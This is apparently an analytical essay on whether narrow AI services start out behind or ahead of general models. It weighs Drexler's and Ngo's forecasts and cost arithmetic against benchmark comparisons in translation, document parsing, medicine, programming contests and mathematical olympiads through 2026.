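Drexler revised part of his view in 2023. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but that language models had shown that a single general technology could provide many different services. He thought this weakened his argument that a general system would be too complex to build, though he still saw no convincing case that powerful unitary agents were worth more than organised groups of task-focused ones.

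### The expectation as an argument

None of the three argued that narrow services will start out worse because new technologies usually do. That expectation needs an argument of its own, roughly this one:

1. New, cheap products usually start out worse than the products they challenge.
2. Narrow AI services are new, cheap products that challenge general agents.
3. So narrow AI services will usually start out worse than general agents.

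The claim about cheap products has little evidence behind it. Only four of Sood and Tellis's 36 technologies were cheaper than the ones they challenged, and two of those four started out worse. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the share of cheaper technologies that start out worse runs from 15 to 85 percent, so we can conclude almost nothing from the record. Disruption theory can't make up for the missing evidence, because a low price alone doesn't make a service disruptive in Christensen's sense.

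### Who came first

The claim that narrow services are the newcomers is weaker still. Companies were already selling narrow services when Drexler's report appeared in January 2019. Drexler noted that separate networks recognised faces, classified images, played Go and translated languages. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general language model, a month after the report. In all these markets, the general model was the newcomer.

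| Market | Already in use | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, early 2020s | Dedicated translation systems | General language models |
| Image recognition, early 2020s | Networks trained to label pictures | General models that accept pictures as well as text |
| Chess and Go, early 2020s | Dedicated game programs | General models asked to play |
| Translation, 2026 | General models | A small model tuned for one pair of languages |

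If newcomers tend to start out worse, the general model should have been behind in the first three rows, and the narrow service should be behind in the last. For translation, this rule leads to opposite predictions a few years apart, so it can't be a reason to think that narrowness itself is a handicap.

Sood and Tellis date a technology's entry from its first commercial product, so each technology enters only once. By 1970, the U.S. Air Force was using Systran, a program that only translated, on Russian texts. Its rivals then were human translators. Machine translation as a narrow service therefore can't have started out worse than general AI agents, which didn't exist yet.

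In Ngo's forecast, the agent is also the newcomer. Ngo expected services to come first and unified agents to overtake them eventually, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves. This fits the traditional pattern, in which a newcomer starts out behind, then overtakes the incumbent and stays ahead. Someone who trusted that pattern could cite it in support of Ngo, and would then expect early general agents to have been worse than the services.

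### Why narrow services are cheap

A narrow service needs less computing power to run, but that is only part of its cost. If developing a system costs $F$ and it performs $N$ tasks over its life, each at a running cost of $c$, the cost per task is

$$\frac{F}{N} + c$$

Drexler argued for training a system centrally and spreading the cost over many copies. This argument can also favour the general model, because it has many more users to spread the cost over.

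Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to develop and performs 100 billion tasks at a running cost of one cent each, for a total of two cents a task. A narrow service built from scratch for $10 million performs 100 million tasks at a running cost of a tenth of a cent each, for a total of about ten cents a task. If its makers instead spend $100,000 adapting a general model that someone else has trained, the total falls to a fifth of a cent. These figures are invented, and many simple services are cheap to build from scratch. But where language models are the main competition, a narrow service is often cheap because it is built on a general model, and a service that relies so heavily on an existing model may not be a new technology.

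### Is a narrow service a separate technology?

Developers commonly turn a general model into a narrow service in one of three ways. They can tune it by training it further on examples of the task, distil it by training a smaller model to imitate its answers, or wrap the unchanged model in instructions, software tools and an interface suited to the job.

Tuning or distilling a model doesn't change the principle it works on. It is still a neural network that learns patterns from examples and uses them to produce an output. In Sood and Tellis's terms, the resulting model is a better filament rather than a new kind of lamp, so their count excludes it.

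Some narrow services rest on a principle of their own. A route planner can find the shortest path with an exact algorithm, and older chess programs searched millions of positions using rules that people had written. A new service of this kind that challenged a general agent would be a fair case to include in the datasets.

The strict definition is also hard to apply to the reversed cases. Machine translation moved from hand-written rules to statistics about matching phrases, and then, in the mid-2010s, to neural networks. Both moves look like changes of principle. The later move from a neural network that only translates to one that also does many other things does not clearly look like one. One could call the general model a new technology because its makers train it on a different objective with far more varied data, but by that standard many narrow systems would be separate technologies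 too. A researcher counting cases would have to settle this before looking at the results.

How developers build a service is a better guide to its starting position than the historical frequency is. Gwern's point about declining to act also applies to narrow services. A developer who tunes or wraps a model can test the result and keep the original if the changes make it worse, so the service should usually start out at least as good as the underlying model on its own task. A distilled model is different because its makers deliberately risk some quality to lower running costs.

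The model underneath may no longer be the best one by launch day, however. Suppose tuning removes 30 percent of a model's errors on a task, and the best general models halve their errors every year. The tuned service enters ahead only if it goes on sale within

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.7)}{\ln 2} \approx 0.51$$

years of the model it is based on, or about six months. A team that takes a year will enter below, with exactly the same product.

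### What would have to match

The historical frequency would apply to AI only if AI services were comparable to the 36 technologies. Those technologies arrived over more than a century, and each had a principle that took years to develop. Thousands of AI services can share one general model, and if that model is weak at arithmetic, most of them will be too. Counting each service as an independent case would repeat, on a larger scale, the problem of counting the monitors separately when they all started out worse than the cathode-ray tube.

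The measure would also have to be fixed in advance. Drexler says users care about a service's scope, quality and reliability, and about the time, cost and effort of getting it. A narrow service loses on scope by definition, and if "cheap" is part of its description, it also wins on cost by definition. That leaves only quality and reliability to test, and the table of steps shows that even these can favour different systems depending on whether one scores the task or the whole job. Gwern would go further and score the final result. He argues that people want to be at their destination without having driven, rather than to have good directions, so a mediocre self-driving car would score fairly well and a superb route planner almost nothing.

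Selection at entry is the hardest condition to check. Someone had to pay to develop and produce each technology in the historical sample before it reached the market, which presumably weeded out many poor ones. A developer can wrap a general AI model and put it on sale in a few days. If selection favoured better products twice as strongly in the old markets as it does among AI services, and nothing else differed, the earlier calculation for unsold technologies would apply, and the share starting out worse would rise from 47 to 64 percent. However, AI developers can also cheaply test their products against competitors before launch, which was harder for a lamp maker in 1900, and this might make selection stricter. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

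### How much weight the frequency deserves

For a narrow service with a new principle of its own, scored on a task that somebody chose beforehand, roughly even odds seem a reasonable place to start. They rest on seven markets with no software among them, so they should give way quickly to direct evidence. One way to express this is to let each historical case count as a fraction $w$ of a real comparison between AI systems. If $b$ of $n$ narrow services turn out to start behind, the estimated share is

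$$\frac{17w + b}{36w + n}$$

If eight out of ten did, the estimate is 54 percent with $w = 1$, where the old lamps and printers still dominate, and 71 percent with $w = 0.1$. The value of $w$ can't be calculated, but the units match so poorly that even 0.1 seems high. For tuned, distilled and wrapped services, a value near zero is easier to defend.

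## Have narrow AI systems started out behind general ones?

Some narrow AI systems started out behind general ones, and others started out ahead. Developers have tested many of both on the same tasks, so a forecaster doesn't have to rely on older technologies such as lamps and printers. But the published comparisons aren't a representative sample. Nobody has listed every narrow AI service that went on sale and scored each one at launch, as Sood and Tellis did for their seven markets, and companies that build narrow systems have more reason to publish the tests they did well on. Counting wins among these comparisons therefore can't show how often narrow services start out ahead, though the scores are better evidence of the conditions under which they do.

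### When the general model was the newcomer

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a general language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. For each task, OpenAI put a few solved examples into the prompt and let the model continue, a method called few-shot prompting, instead of training it separately. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) compares the results with the best earlier scores, most of which came from systems that researchers had fine-tuned for a single task.

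The comparison covers 32 tasks, counting each direction of translation separately. GPT-3 started out ahead on five and behind on 27. The table shows all five wins and four of the losses.

| Task | GPT-3 | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| French to English | 39.2 | 35.0 |
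| German to English | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| Romanian to English | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| Choosing the best ending (HellaSwag) | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| Reasoning about facts and numbers in a text (DROP) | 36.5 | 89.1 |

Even five may be too many, because OpenAI doubted that the French and German records were the true state of the art, and the LAMBADA record belonged to another general model. But few-shot prompting is a hard test, because GPT-3 got at most a few dozen examples of most tasks. Many of the fine-tuned systems it was compared with were also general language models with extra training, which means much of the gap was between tuned and untuned general models.

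General models closed a good part of that gap within three years. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 95.3 on HellaSwag, almost ten points above the record GPT-3 had missed. On DROP it scored 80.9, more than twice GPT-3's score but still below the earlier record of 89.1.

#### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI's general model o3 started out ahead of o1-ioi, an earlier specialist from the same company. In 2024 OpenAI adapted o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering, for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The adapted model, o1-ioi, had extra training on code and a hand-designed procedure for choosing among thousands of candidate programs. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1 and o1-ioi with o3, o1's general successor.

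| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | Score on the IOI 2024 problems, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi (specialist) | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 (general) | 2724 | 395.64 |

The specialist, o1-ioi, was rated far above the general model it came from, and o3 was then rated almost as far above o1-ioi. By the usual formula for such ratings, o3's 510-point lead means it would finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95 percent of the time. It also generated fewer candidate programs, about 1,000 for each IOI problem, while o1-ioi generated 10,000 for each part of a problem. However, o1-ioi took part in the live contest, while OpenAI tested o3 on the problems afterwards. OpenAI had also given o3 much more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being general.

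Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest in the contest, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point below a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

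A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The problems were different, so the scores of 35 and 28 aren't directly comparable, but the later models clearly needed less help. As Chen's title indicates, a model from the Chinese company RedNote had a perfect score by July 2026.

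The narrow systems in both contests, o1-ioi and AlphaProof, can also count as newcomers. They were ahead of the general models of the day when they first appeared, but neither entered a market, because their makers built them for research and never put them on sale.

### When the narrow system was the newcomer

#### Reading documents

Specialist systems have beaten general ones most clearly in document parsing, which turns an image of a page into text, tables and formulas that a computer can use. A common test, OmniDocBench, scores systems out of 100. According to *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (2026), the specialist GLM-OCR scored 94.62 on version 1.5 in March 2026, against 90.33 for Google's general model Gemini 3 Pro. GLM-OCR has 0.9 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop.

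Specialist models kept their lead on version 1.6. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 95.75 for the specialist MinerU2.5-Pro, 92.91 for Gemini 3 Pro and 86.59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In October, Alibaba's OvisOCR3, which has 0.8 billion parameters, scored 96.74, according to *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026). That is less than half as far from a perfect 100 as Gemini 3 Pro's score.

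These margins may overstate the specialists' lead, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025 and stronger general models had appeared by mid-2026. Some specialists also lose to general models. *Logics-Parsing-Omni Technical Report* (2026) puts its own model slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro on a test that the model's developers wrote. In *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026), which uses physically degraded pages, the specialist PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 93.19 to 89.24, but two other specialists, MinerU2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-OCR, scored below Gemini 3 Pro, at 88.96 and 73.99.

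#### Medicine

In medicine, the result depends on the task. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that models with 345 million parameters, trained on hospital staff's notes about patients, were substantially better at extracting information from such notes than much larger general models working from a prompt.

On medical exam questions, however, the narrow system started out ahead. In May 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model tuned for medicine, scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American licensing exam. GPT-4 had scored 81.4 percent with simple prompting. That November, Microsoft researchers raised GPT-4's score to 90.2 percent by improving the prompts, without training the model further on medicine. Microsoft's *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that this method needed about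 a tenth as many calls to the model as Med-PaLM 2's.

In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 beat every medical language model in the comparison, but it scored only 71.3 on picking out disease names in a text, against 90.0 for the best specialised system. The medical models beat general models of the same size on reasoning questions, so medical training helped, but not enough to make up for GPT-4's much greater scale.

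These are all tests on stored text, and performance with patients could differ. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) found no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better than general ones in daily clinical work. The question was still open in late 2026. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites one article reporting that general models outperform specialised clinical tools, and another arguing that limited benchmarks limit how far that conclusion can be taken.

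#### Coding and contests

Cursor, which makes a code editor, released the coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. The company built it by training Kimi K2.5, a general model, further on code and realistic programming sessions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 61.3 on Cursor's own test, 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and describes the last two as comparable to the best systems' scores, at a lower price. But models with similar scores on a public test can still differ considerably in ability. Cursor itself has criticized a related test, SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3 on it and the much stronger GPT-5 only 74.9.

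*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-controlled comparison. The NVIDIA researchers tuned two of the company's general Nemotron models for programming contests and tested the smaller one, Nano-CC, against general models with one attempt per problem.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 (a university contest) | LiveCodeBench Pro |
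|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano before tuning | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC (specialist) | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron Ultra (general) | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (general) | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (general) | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Tuning more than doubled the small model's score on every test. That brought it level with a general model that uses about 18 times as many parameters at each step, but it remained well behind GLM-5.2. On these results, whether Nano-CC is better or worse than general models depends on which one it is compared with.

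NVIDIA then tuned the larger model on GLM-5.2's worked solutions and ran it during IOI 2026. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run used up to 760 processors at once, and the olympiad's organisers did not supervise it. Ficek and colleagues compared the system with people, not with a general model given the same search, so the result doesn't show whether it started out ahead of general systems or behind them.

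In mathematics, a specialized system also started out behind general models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combined a general Nemotron model with two versions tuned for olympiad proofs. It scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold cutoff, and used about 4,800 processor-hours, which would cost about $14,400 at $3 per hour. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline reports giving the same problems to general models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23, Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 for 12 cents.

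The difference is enormous, but the 12-cent gold medal is less certain than it looks. Cline chose the best of several attempts and counted only that run's cost. Other AI models also graded the proofs, whereas official olympiad graders marked NVIDIA's. Moshkov and colleagues found that AI graders had given their own system about two points too many, all on problems 3 and 6. DeepSeek V4 Flash received five of its 30 points on those two problems. If it had received one point on each, as the NVIDIA system did from the official graders, it would have scored 27 and missed gold.

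### How cost changes the answer

The best recent example of a cheap newcomer is a general system, Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1, 2026, and handles software engineering, science and office work. It completed 65.4 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but its attraction is its price. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes it as promising faster and cheaper coding, with tradeoffs in performance and licensing.

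Amazon (2026) reports results on 12 tests. Ergo scored higher than Opus 5.5 on two, including the public coding test DeepSWE (74.2 to 71.3), and lower on the other ten. It scored lower than the best closed model on every test. By the definition of a dominant technology, then, Ergo started out worse than the one it challenged.

Ergo completes a smaller share of tasks than Opus 5.5 but may well be ahead on performance per dollar. Amazon reports that Ergo costs $1.41 per task on its coding test but gives no cost for Opus 5.5. Ergo is ahead if Opus 5.5 costs more than about $1.84 per task. If Opus 5.5 cost ten times as much as Ergo, or $14.10 per task, dividing by the success rates would give a cost per completed task of about $2.20 for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus 5.5.

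Failures cost money too, however, because somebody has to notice them and do the work another way. If an attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $s$, and a failure costs $D$ to put right, the expected cost of a task is

$$c + (1-s)D$$

Under the same price assumption, Ergo is cheaper only if $D$ is less than about $64. An hour of a programmer's time may cost more than that, so a company whose programmers repair each failure by hand might save money by using a model that costs ten times as much.

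It could also use both. Suppose an automatic test shows reliably whether a program works. The company can try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus 5.5, at an average cost of

$$1.41 + 0.346 \times 14.10 \approx 6.29$$

dollars a task. That is less than half the price of using Opus 5.5 for everything, and should complete at least as many tasks. The saving would be somewhat smaller in practice, since the tasks that defeat Ergo are probably harder and cost Opus 5.5 more than average.

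Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that most of the requests an AI agent makes are fairly simple, and that developers waste money by sending them all to one large general model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and large ones only for the hardest cases. Both arguments require small models to be good enough for most steps, but not to start out ahead of large ones.

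### What separates the wins from the losses

The table sorts the main cases by how the newcomer started out. Developers and testers reported costs in different forms, so costs are not comparable across rows.

| Newcomer | Task | Newcomer's score | Rival's score | Size or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow, entered above** | | | | |
| Med-PaLM 2, 2023 | Medical exam questions | 86.5 | 81.4 (GPT-4) | About 10 times the calls of GPT-4's later method |
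| o1-ioi, 2024 | Codeforces rating | 2214 | 1673 (o1) | Thousands of candidates per problem |
| GLM-OCR, March 2026 | Document parsing | 94.62 | 90.33 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.9 billion parameters |
| OvisOCR3, October 2026 | Document parsing | 96.74 | 92.91 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.8 billion parameters |
| **Narrow or cheap, entered below** | | | | |
| Nano-CC, 2026 | IOI 2025, one attempt | 48.5% | 66.0% (GLM-5.2) | 3 billion parameters active at a time |
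| NVIDIA's olympiad system, 2026 | IMO 2026 | 30 | 42 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 4,800 processor-hours against $3.23 |
| Ergo, December 2026 (cheap, not narrow) | Amazon's coding test | 65.4% | 85.3% (Opus 5.5) | $1.41 per task |
| **General, entered above** | | | | |
| o3, 2025 | IOI 2024 | 395.64 | 213 (o1-ioi) | Fewer candidates than o1-ioi |
| **General, entered mostly below** | | | | |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 32 language tasks | Ahead on 5 | Ahead on 27 | 175 billion parameters |

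#### Breadth of the task

Specialized document systems do best at copying what is on the page. GLM-OCR beat Gemini 3 Pro at that but did worse at extracting key information, such as the total on a receipt. OvisOCR3 led on most tasks, but it described figures only about as well as the general model Qwen3.8-Max.

*Dr. DocBench* (2026) tested systems on difficult, expert-level documents. MinerU, a small specialist model, was the best at tables. GPT-5.5, a general model, was the best at extracting text and ordering it correctly, partly because users could tell it what to extract, which MinerU doesn't allow. *ParseBench* (2026) likewise describes specialised parsers as excellent at page layout but weaker on formats unlike those in their training data.

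MinerU2.5-Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro on clean pages but trailed it by about eight points on skewed ones (81.26 to 89.45). A specialized model can therefore do worse on a customer's varied documents than its score on the task it was built for would suggest.

#### Data the general model lacks

Hospital notes are confidential, full of abbreviations and mostly absent from the public internet, so general models learn little about them. But general models are trained on much of the material for medical exams, which is in textbooks and on websites. This probably explains why the small clinical models kept an advantage on notes while Med-PaLM 2 soon lost its lead on exam questions.

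Cursor has a similar advantage, since its engineers can build training exercises around the way people use its editor. Specialised systems can also learn from labelled examples. The score of 90.0 for picking out disease names came from systems trained on names the annotators had marked, including where each one began and ended. GPT-4 may have recognised many of the same diseases but lost points for marking the boundaries of their names differently.

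Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction are more extreme cases. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from decades of weather records, and AlphaFold 2 learned from the protein structures that laboratories had worked out. Both are evidence that narrow AI can start out very strong. But their main rivals when they were introduced were physical simulations, laboratory methods and other specialised programs, so they don't show how narrow AI compares with general agents.

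#### Exact checking of answers

If a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones, a weak system can make up for its weakness by trying many times. With $n$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A system that is right only 2 percent of the time would then have a 98 percent chance of finding a correct answer in 200 attempts. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller but can still be large. At IOI 2024, o1-ioi scored 213 when it had to choose 50 programs to submit for each problem. When OpenAI let it submit 10,000 and used the contest's own tests to pick out the good ones, it scored 362.

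Exact checking also provides training material. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself because the rules determine who won, and AlphaProof could practise on millions of statements because Lean could check its proofs. Without an exact checker, this kind of search can settle on a wrong answer that looks right, as happened when AI graders scored NVIDIA's olympiad proofs too highly.

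Narrow systems don't keep this advantage for long, because developers can train general models on the same checkable problems. OpenAI's researchers designed o1-ioi's checking procedure by hand. During training, o3 learned to do something similar without being shown how. It wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check the answers of a faster one.

#### How soon the next general model arrives

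Med-PaLM 2 led on medical exam questions for about six months, and o1-ioi led at programming for a little over three months. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 led in olympiad mathematics for about a year, until general models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each of these systems would probably have started out behind general models if it had been released a year later.

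Specialized document models have kept their lead longer as a group, though individual models have been overtaken. GLM-OCR's score from March 2026 would no longer be the best, and some of the specialized models that have passed it were built from newer general models. OvisOCR3, for instance, is a tuned version of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Progress in general models can therefore help developers improve a specialized model if they are willing to rebuild it.

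Timing made a large difference to Ergo as well. It beats Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 of Amazon's 12 tests. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's newest Opus model until July 24, 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 was dated. Had Amazon finished the same model in early July, it would have led the best Opus model on nearly every test, but by December it was behind on ten of the 12.
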